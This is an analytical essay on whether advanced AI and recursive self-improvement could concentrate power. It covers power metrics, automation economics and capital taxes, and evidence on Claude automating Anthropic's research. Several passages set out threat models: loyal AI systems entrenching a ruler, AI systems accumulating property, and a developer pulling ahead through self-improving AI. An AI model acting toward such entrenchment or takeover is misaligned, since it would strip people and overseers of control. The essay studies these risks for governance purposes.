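# Would advanced AI and self-augmentation concentrate power further, and how could AI reconcile competing human interests?

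## What power is, how it is distributed today, and what the question asks

Power concentration is the movement of control over a society's decisions, wealth and means of force into fewer hands. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do most of the work that people do now, whoever controlled the systems would need little help from anyone else, and researchers in AI governance have begun to ask how much say the rest of the population would keep. Other researchers build AI systems that gather opinions, draft compromises or negotiate, in the hope of settling disputes between people who want different things. The question here is whether advanced AI, together with machines and people that improve their own abilities, would leave power in fewer hands than today, and how AI could reconcile competing interests without giving one party lasting control.

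### Power, and when its concentration becomes extreme

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. In 2026, Stead and Hobbs adapted this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over other people's resistance. The newer definition also covers power that meets no resistance. If a firm runs a port with machines instead of two thousand dockers and nobody resists, it is not obvious that its power has grown under Weber's definition. Under the newer one it has, because the firm can now unload its ships whether or not any dockers agree to help.

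Michael Mann, another sociologist, distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power rests on shaping what people believe and think right, economic power on controlling production and trade, military power on organised force, and political power on running a state with its laws, taxes and officials. People who hold one kind can often buy or seize another, but not always completely. A newspaper owner may swing an election but still be unable to collect taxes, and a general who controls all of a country's tanks cannot make its citizens believe him. These limits have given everyone else some protection. AI might weaken that protection, because the same systems could write propaganda, run factories, steer weapons and process tax returns.

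Even a large lead in all four falls short of domination. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme concentration: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, meaning so hard to reverse that nobody can meaningfully contest it. The actor might acquire power through unequal access to the best models, through control of the chips and data centres that run them, or because AI multiplies an advantage the actor already has, such as a government's security services.

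Nvidia, the American chip designer, shows that a company can acquire power through AI without disempowering people. According to Stead and Hobbs, its products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Yet some of its largest customers design rival chips, the US government decides which products it may sell to China, and no population has lost its vote or livelihood to Nvidia.

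Brazil is a partial case of disempowerment without entrenchment. Its democratic institutions deteriorated under President Jair Bolsonaro, but voters were still able to remove him in the 2022 election. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, records a "U-turn" in 2023, its term for a country that slides towards autocracy and then recovers (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The decline had little to do with AI and stopped well short of dictatorship. Latinoamérica21 also reports the survey's warning that polarisation persists and that the 2026 elections would be decisive.

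Such reversals have been possible because rulers have needed other people. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state depend on generals and senior officials who could turn against them, company leaders depend on boards and executives, and governments depend on the labour, military service and cooperation of ordinary citizens. A person or group's leverage is whatever they can withhold to make the powerful take account of them. If loyal AI systems took over these functions one after another, power would become entrenched. Power could also become entrenched in two ways that do not depend on lost leverage. AI systems might preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death, which used to be a common occasion for change, and a society might become unable to do without such systems.

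### How power is distributed today

No actor comes near that state today. The United States has the largest national economy, with output of $30.6 trillion in 2025, or 26.1% of the world's, according to Statistics Times' *GDP of United States* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) data. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has since raised the world total for that year to $118.2 trillion, which would lower the share to 25.9%. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences, China's economy is larger by 11.7 trillion international dollars in 2026 (Statistics Times, 2026).

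Economic growth has become concentrated in fewer countries. The IMF counted 32 countries producing 95% of world growth in October, down from 54 in April, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund attributes the shift partly to demand for AI and partly to the supply shock from the war in Iran.

Companies are far smaller than the biggest states. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, states that no company earns as much as 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion a year). Even comparing a company's revenue with national output would overstate the company's size, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while national output does not count such purchases twice. Personal incomes, however, are unequal, with over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day.

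The best measure of the distribution of political power is how many people can vote their rulers out. Nord and colleagues call a country an electoral democracy if it holds free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, lets parties form and compete, and keeps speech, media and civil society reasonably free around elections. A liberal democracy adds working checks on the executive and the rule of law. At the end of 2025, about 2.2 billion people, 26% of humanity, lived in democracies, with 19% in electoral democracies and 7% in liberal ones. The other 74% lived in autocracies, up from half twenty years earlier.

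Reclassifying one country can change these shares substantially. The liberal figure fell to 7% largely because Nord and colleagues moved the United States, with its 343 million people, into the electoral category. Their count of 87 democracies could also be anywhere from 74 to 95, allowing for borderline cases. But the decline is hard to dispute, and the average citizen's level of democracy has been falling since 2003, long before AI could have been the cause.

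AI's own inputs are in far fewer hands, though how few depends on the measure. Nvidia's 83% share is measured in money. By computing capacity, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of what the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google was second with a little over a fifth, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, whoever designs them, as Stead and Hobbs note.

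The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at roughly 25% and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is difficult to reconcile with Epoch's total because it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% together. Epoch's shares are approximate because the institute assigns ownership informally, from company accounts and analysts' estimates (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

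Some of the largest users of AI chips own few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models of their time, and they rent nearly all their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind follows at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. OpenAI's share is 10 to 15% of the world's working capacity, and the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half, according to a separate Epoch AI estimate. Control over AI is therefore split between the companies that build the models and those that own the chips, and some of the owners, Google above all, compete with the developers that rent from them.

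### Two kinds of self-augmentation

These proportions could shift if some actors learn to raise their own abilities. The term self-augmentation covers two processes that work quite differently.

AI systems may help to build better AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes the scenario that worries people most, in which AI becomes able to do AI research as well as human scientists. Each generation of systems then speeds up work on the next, and the first developer to reach that point may gain a growing lead over its competitors. Because these improvements are software, their owner can copy them onto every suitable chip it has available.

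People may also augment themselves by working with AI, having devices implanted, or selecting embryos for their genes. The gains go to individuals and spread one customer or patient at a time, and those from embryo selection take a generation to arrive. Machine self-improvement could strengthen a single organisation quickly, whereas human augmentation would more likely concentrate power, if at all, by separating people who can afford it from those who cannot.

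### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants answer over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking ahead to 2030.

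Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity, behind three risks that tied at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it an average 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carry on as they are (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%). The figure fell to 11% under pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. When the whole panel could pick three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One participant thought the risk was so persistent because the entities that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

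The 18% should be read with caution, because the category that the experts rated combines the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits, and "catastrophic" covers a financial loss above $100 billion as well as authoritarian lock-in. An expert could give a high probability without expecting anything as drastic as extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consists of risk specialists, some self-nominated, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. They read the percentages as summaries of belief. The ranking is more informative, since it shows that people who work on AI risk place power centralisation alongside weapons.

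### Interests, preferences and three ways to reconcile them

The other half of the question concerns conflicts between people's interests. A person's interests are what would make their life go better, as they would judge it with good information and time to think. Their stated preferences are what they say they want in a poll, a vote or a conversation with a chatbot. The two differ when people know too little, answer a badly framed question, or misstate their wishes for tactical reasons. An AI system must infer people's interests from what they say and do.

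The three basic ways to reconcile competing claims are voting, deliberation and bargaining. Suppose nine households share a courtyard. Four want parking, with a garden as their second choice. Three want a playground, then a garden. Two want a garden, then a playground.

Voting uses a fixed rule to turn many rankings into one collective choice, a process theorists call preference aggregation. If each household names its favourite, parking wins with four votes. If the least popular option drops out and its supporters move to their second choice, the playground beats parking by five to four. If the households compare the options two at a time, the garden beats parking by five to four and the playground by six to three. The households' preferences are the same in all three counts, so only the choice of rule changes the winner.

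Deliberation means that people give each other reasons before they decide, and may change their minds. An hour's discussion might reveal that the car owners need the space only overnight and that the children play only in the afternoon. The car owners' interest is then narrower than their demand for parking, and a garden with a few spaces open after eight could serve it. But confident speakers have more influence than they should, and a meeting can end with nothing decided. Deliberation in government is also declining. Nord and colleagues, who measure how far rulers justify decisions publicly and respect counterarguments, find it worsening over the past decade in 26 countries and improving in 11.

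In bargaining, the terms of a trade depend on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose that using a courtyard as a garden instead of parking is worth €900 a year in total to the five households without cars, and that the four car owners would need €500 to give up their spaces. If cars already fill the courtyard, the car owners can hold out for a payment between €500 and €900. If the lease reserves the courtyard as a garden until everyone agrees otherwise, the car owners would have to buy the others out, which would cost more than the parking is worth to them, so they receive nothing. The courtyard ends up as a garden in both cases, but the side that would do better if the talks failed gets better terms.

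An AI system that counts votes, chairs meetings or negotiates payments could also shift power towards whoever controls it. The same four questions therefore apply to an AI system that settles disputes and to one that commands an army. Who holds control, and is there a single controller, meaning one person, company, state or AI system whose decisions no one else can block or undo? What can everyone else still withhold, whether work, taxes, votes or obedience? Can those who lose reverse the outcome later? Who can change the rules?

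## Full automation and the ownership of capital

Most people live on wages, which employers pay because they need people's work. Under full automation, machines could do all economically valuable work at least as well and as cheaply as people, so employers would no longer need human workers, and income would come mainly from owning capital. If ownership also became concentrated, a small group could hold most of a society's economic power without having to seize it.

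In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect roughly this outcome unless governments redistribute. They build on the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who they think was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

### Piketty's claim and the elasticity of substitution

Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones and earn higher returns on it. For instance, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

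Trammell and Patel accept this much. The dispute is about the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. Owning nearly all of something causes great income inequality only if that thing earns a large part of all income. For example, two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income. Piketty's argument requires the capital share to rise as the rich accumulate capital, and whether it does depends on how easily machines can replace workers.

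Economists measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. A standard production function makes the consequences easy to calculate:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). If firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r). In the table below, a is 0.4, labour stays at one unit and capital rises from one unit to ten.

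| | Capital = 1 | Capital = 10, elasticity 0.5 | Capital = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.48 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 68% |
| Income of capital owners | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 |
| Income of workers | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.12 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners' income falls to a quarter of its former level even though they have ten times the capital, because machines are worth little without enough people to run them. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to a group that owns all the oases in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less. With an elasticity of 2, the extra machines stay useful and the owners' income rises almost sixfold. Workers' income nearly doubles, so a falling labour share need not make workers poorer, although it does leave them further behind the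 owners.

Economists call two inputs gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Most evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements. In 2019, Knoblach and colleagues, whom Trammell and Patel cite, reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found strong support for this, at least in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40%, which would be unlikely if accumulation kept pushing it up. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, as we would expect if labour limits production. If machines could already replace workers, each improvement in machines would permanently speed up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

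Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Capital was scarcer there, relative to output, than before or since, yet its share of income dipped, whereas complementarity would have raised it. Two countries in one period are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially because both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that this pattern disappears when one excludes housing and corrects for depreciation and changing prices.

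### How automation would change the result

Under full automation, machines would run, repair and build other machines. A new machine would no longer need a worker, so the economy would move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one, and the capital share would approach 100% as capital kept growing. People might still work, since Trammell and Patel require only that capital be abundant and that every good or service, or a close substitute for it, have an automated version.

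Incomes would then become about as unequal as ownership. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of public companies is even more concentrated: the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the population owns 1%. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for shares would be 0.9, so Trammell and Patel's estimate of "well over 0.9" is reasonable. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

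The type of asset people own matters too. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips, robots or electricity. The companies that gain most from AI may be young private firms, whose shares small investors usually cannot buy. Private firms' portion of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Trammell later played down the worry about private firms in a June 2026 interview with Patel. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

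Inequality would settle at a very high level if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, but neither is likely. Suppose two equally rich families have no income except a 10% return on their wealth, and one reinvests 90% of that income while the other reinvests 60%. After fifty years, the first family would be four times as rich as the second. If the first family earned 12% instead, it would be nine times as rich.

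Today wages let people without capital start saving, and founders without inherited money sometimes build the fastest-growing companies. Under full automation, AI systems could found companies for their owners. Heirs could still squander a fortune, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent this, since an heir who lost everything would have no wage to recover with. The largest fortunes would go to people who started rich, saved the most and followed the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on risky investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

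Poor countries would be in a similar position to people without capital. For about 75 years they have grown faster, on average, than rich ones. They had plenty of labour that lacked good equipment, so importing existing machines and methods raised output quickly. If machines no longer needed workers, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Few poor countries could rely on natural resources instead, since resources earn only around 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

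In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised such countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, through sovereign wealth funds or subsidies for citizens who invest. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who also took part, raised the more hopeful possibility that freely available models would let poor countries skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. Free models would help as long as these countries' workers remained useful, but would help less under full automation, because the countries would still need chips and robots to use them.

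### The labour share so far, and where it might stop

Current data show no collapse of the labour share. Wages have taken around 60% of national income for a very long time. Trammell and Patel mention that the capital share in the US nonfarm business sector recently rose to as much as 44%, but the figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Imas told Patel that even the labour share's decline over the past few decades may be due to accounting changes, and cited research by Atkinson in which the share has not fallen when defined consistently. He also said that employment among prime-age Americans was at its highest since 2000. However, Minniti and colleagues found in 2025 that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

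None of this is strong evidence about full automation. As long as production needs people at some stage, better machines make their work more valuable, and the labour share could even rise until the last such stage disappears. Trammell suggested looking at whole supply chains instead. When we include the labour that goes into the machines and materials, capital earns a steady share of about 50% of the value of American computers and electronics, so even this industry is far from running without people. A product whose entire supply chain ran without people would be the first real sign of the change he expects.

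In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that the capital share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. He points out that a 100% share requires either that people have no comparative advantage in anything or that capital grow without limit relative to labour. Capital can keep growing this way only if the return on each additional machine always covers what savers demand for postponing spending, perhaps 3 to 5% a year, plus the machine's loss of value. Rapid progress makes existing machines obsolete sooner, so the advances that help machines replace workers also raise the return that investors need. Albrecht considers a 30% annual loss of value plausible for the most advanced AI hardware.

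In the right-hand economy in the table, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below 16%. If savers want 3% and machines lose 5% of their value a year, investors need only 8%, so capital grows forever and its share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 30% a year, investors need 33%, and accumulation stops when capital has roughly doubled, with the capital share at 48%. However, a technology that slightly more than doubled output from the same inputs would lift the minimum return above 33% and remove that limit. Advances in AI would both help and hinder accumulation, and there is no obvious reason to expect one effect to be larger.

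If capital's share of national income rose to 70% and stopped there, the change would still be drastic, but workers would keep some power because they could withhold the labor that earned them the other 30%.

Imas thinks people will also keep paying for services in which they want a human involved, such as having a doctor deliver a diagnosis in person. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. The human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, whereas the number of copies did not affect the value of the AI print. If consumers grew tired of machine-made goods, their spending could shift to human services and keep the labour share high.

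Trammell is more cautious than the essay. He agrees that the capital share "could go either way", but still expects it to rise. He suggests that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines supplied new kinds of goods, and singers remained a negligible part of the economy. He adds that people who never tire of what capital can buy will save more than others and may eventually own most of it. Their tastes would then largely determine what the economy produces.

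### Abundance, competition and property rights

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether it would matter who owns the robots if AI could do every job, since it could then provide everyone with food, clothing and any service they like. He also expects new kinds of work, pointing out that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later.

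But cheap goods still have a price, and a person with neither wages nor capital cannot pay it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital*, replying to the investor Garry Tan, who argued that open markets would serve people better than redistribution. Mowshowitz would happily live a long and comfortable life while others owned galaxies, provided the political system stayed stable, and he thinks a very small tax could pay for such lives. He worries more that the rich can turn wealth into power over elections, officials and the media. Thompson's argument is about consumption and does not address that concern.

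Competition might instead prevent the great fortunes from forming. Imas contrasted electricity with social media. Electricity companies are often monopolies, yet most of the benefits went to the people and businesses using the power, while social media platforms kept most of the profits. If free models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, AI could resemble electricity. The developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of its value, which gives this some support. Trammell and Patel note that much of the rest goes to the owners of whatever the technology needs to be useful. Competition among AI companies could therefore make models cheap and still leave the owners of data centres, robots and power plants with most of the income.

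Today's property rights also might not survive. Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI this capable would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz says Trammell and Patel take for granted that people will survive and thrive, keep most of the capital, make sensible decisions about it in a world of AI systems that outthink them, and live under a government that can collect taxes. He argues that if AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would end up with nearly all the capital.

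Trammell and Patel can answer that they set out to trace what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy, and Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions. The objection does limit what we can learn from the essay about the future, but it offers little comfort to people without capital. If courts stopped protecting property, machines and land would probably go to whoever could hold them by force, and there might be fewer of those people than there are shareholders today.

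### Taxes on software and taxes on machines

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive and global tax on capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this tax with other proposals in a single model. The results depend heavily on which part of the AI economy a government taxes.

In the model, output requires physical capital, such as chips and robots, and cognitive work by people or AI software. Hardware and cognitive work are gross complements, since a robot needs instructions and instructions need something to carry them out. While AI is only a tool, people remain the scarce input and keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, it replaces human cognitive work, and software soon becomes plentiful because its owners can copy it onto any suitable machine. There is then so much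 software relative to hardware that software's share of income shrinks, as capital's does in the table's middle column. In the long run, the shares of human work and AI software both fall to zero, and physical capital's share rises to 100%.

This is why a tax on AI services would become less effective at reducing inequality over time. The best-known version is a token tax, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process. At first it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because the ownership of AI services is even more concentrated than that of capital. Later it would apply to a vanishing share of the economy, while a capital tax would apply to the share that keeps growing. If a government taxed all capital income at 50% and distributed the revenue equally as a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone), the variance of incomes in the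 fully automated economy would fall to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Universal basic capital would change who owns capital. Each person would receive a right to part of the income from capital. They could not sell or add to this right, and the income would grow automatically with the capital stock. A basic income leaves ownership unchanged, so the owners would keep the motive and the means to hide capital, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Imas also worries that under a basic income, people's basic needs would depend on whoever holds office. He and Patel agreed that the difficulty with basic capital is choosing the assets. A fund of shares in today's AI companies would be worth little if an unknown robotics firm overtook them.

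The token tax may not fade. Software's share reaches zero only if software outgrows hardware indefinitely, but Growiec and colleagues also assume in their baseline that hardware and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run. Under that assumption, their formula would give the owners of AI software a constant share, which a government could keep taxing.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that AI owners do keep their profits. In his main simulations, they collect about an eighth of national output as licence fees, or about a quarter if automation increases their market power. He still finds token taxes weak, because in a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, the fees go abroad. Only a levy on revenue earned in the country, or on payments leaving it, captures much of them. His simulations also support the distinction between income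 and ownership. Wealth taxes reduce the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax combined with a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. Wossnig stresses that these figures depend on simplifying assumptions, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will invest in fewer machines until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then earn less because they have less equipment. International agreement would not prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

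This problem is serious while wages matter, but becomes less so as they shrink relative to what a government could pay out. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would then come from accumulating capital. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, since people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. During the transition, a consumption tax might do less harm, because at a constant rate it does not discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating, so a country worried about owners' political power as well as their standard of living would need further measures.

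### Who would enact the tax

Growiec and colleagues take the tax rate in their model as given, with no voters, legislators or lobbyists to set it. They deliberately leave out how markets work and how households decide to save. They also assume that capital ownership stays as unequal as it is now unless a government intervenes, whereas Trammell and Patel expect it to grow more unequal. Growiec and colleagues analyse redistribution only for the case where AI has not taken over the economy. If AI systems came to own most capital, inequality among people might even fall, because everyone would share in a small and stagnant remainder.

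In Trammell and Patel's scenario, many rich owners could go on competing under an elected government, which would fall well short of extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it. Other people would no longer have work to withhold, but they could still vote for redistribution. Trammell and Patel think that voting for it might even become easier, since the state would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work, and people tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

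Trammell and Patel say this holds only "as long as democracy lasts", and governments that did not depend on taxpayers' work would have less reason to keep democracy. They suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might retain influence because they could still do damage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, expects people to lose that capacity too. If he is right, the time to spread ownership is while most people still earn wages, before the inequality that would justify the policy has fully appeared.

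National governments would also struggle to act alone, because investors can put new machines wherever taxes are lowest. If all profits were reinvested in the low-tax country, at a 5% return it would have twice as much capital as a rival that started with the same amount in about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Other governments can punish tax havens today because havens have small economies, but a country that attracted most of the world's machines might outgrow every country that wanted to sanction it. Trammell and Patel's remaining hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will help governments monitor one another and make binding promises.

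## AI that improves AI, and whether one developer or country could stay ahead

A frontier developer could pull far ahead of its rivals if its AI systems took over AI research, because each improvement would help to find the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company says it has not achieved. Power could also shift without full automation, since a developer gains on its rivals whenever AI speeds up its research more than theirs. How much it gains depends on its initial lead, how much each improvement speeds up the next, and how quickly its ideas and models leak.

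### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can help improve AI. Human researchers and AI systems look for better ways to train models, then run experiments to test their ideas. These experiments need a great deal of computing power. The paper cites an estimate that they used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. When an idea works, it raises algorithmic efficiency, so the developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The developer can then train a more capable model with the same computing power and use it to look for further ideas.

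The loop sustains itself if progress keeps getting faster without extra staff or chips. For this to happen, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. A one-point gain therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) to produce another one-point gain.

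Evidence from Cunningham and colleagues suggests a gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which gives the 9% figure when spread over 16 points. The loop would have needed roughly a tenfold gain to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period, although they expect the gain per point to be rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, two of them add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

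An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and even eliminating it would only halve the total. Other parts of the process may require human judgement, better data, or more experiments than the developer has chips to run. Some methods also help mainly in very large training runs, so rivals with less computing power would gain little by copying them.

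*Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and chips to a problem leads to more repetition.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop in which AI improves AI with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Outside observers could easily misjudge whether a developer is above that threshold, because the number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because the developer is buying more chips.

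### How a constant lead becomes a larger gap

A rival that is four months behind reaches the leader's present level in four months. How much weaker it is in the meantime depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
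| 4 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.68 | 2.83 | 512 |

We can think of capability here as the amount of research that AI systems can do on a given number of chips. If the leader's capability is 1.26 times its rival's, it does in four weeks what takes the rival five, and if the ratio is 16, it does in one week what takes the rival almost four months. The rival is the same length of time behind in both cases, and ideas may be leaking to it just as fast. So if progress became very fast, the lag of six to nine months at which Imas thought free models could keep AI companies' profits down would offer much less protection.

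The lead, measured in months, could also grow. If the leader doubled its speed while the rival kept its old pace and learned nothing from the leader, a four-month lead would become a 16-month lead within a year. But if the leader reached a limit that more research could not overcome, the rival would reach the same limit four months later and the gap would close. A temporary acceleration matters for power mainly if the leader can use it to gain something lasting, such as most of the world's chips.

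### Evidence from Anthropic in 2026

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to an index Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large portions under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

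To build this index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If that model overrates automation, it probably does so every month, so the increase over time is more informative than any single month's figure. Neither measures how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster.

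In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible.

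METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question from inside the company. In its November report, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. However, the estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

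Anthropic's and METR's findings can be reconciled, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, whereas Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That would be a large effect, but still compatible with what Anthropic said in August.

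It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will continue. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored fewer than five points higher. But the figures come partly from informal polls on Slack. Even if they were correct for individual productivity, they would overstate the gain in total research effort, because experiments still need chips.

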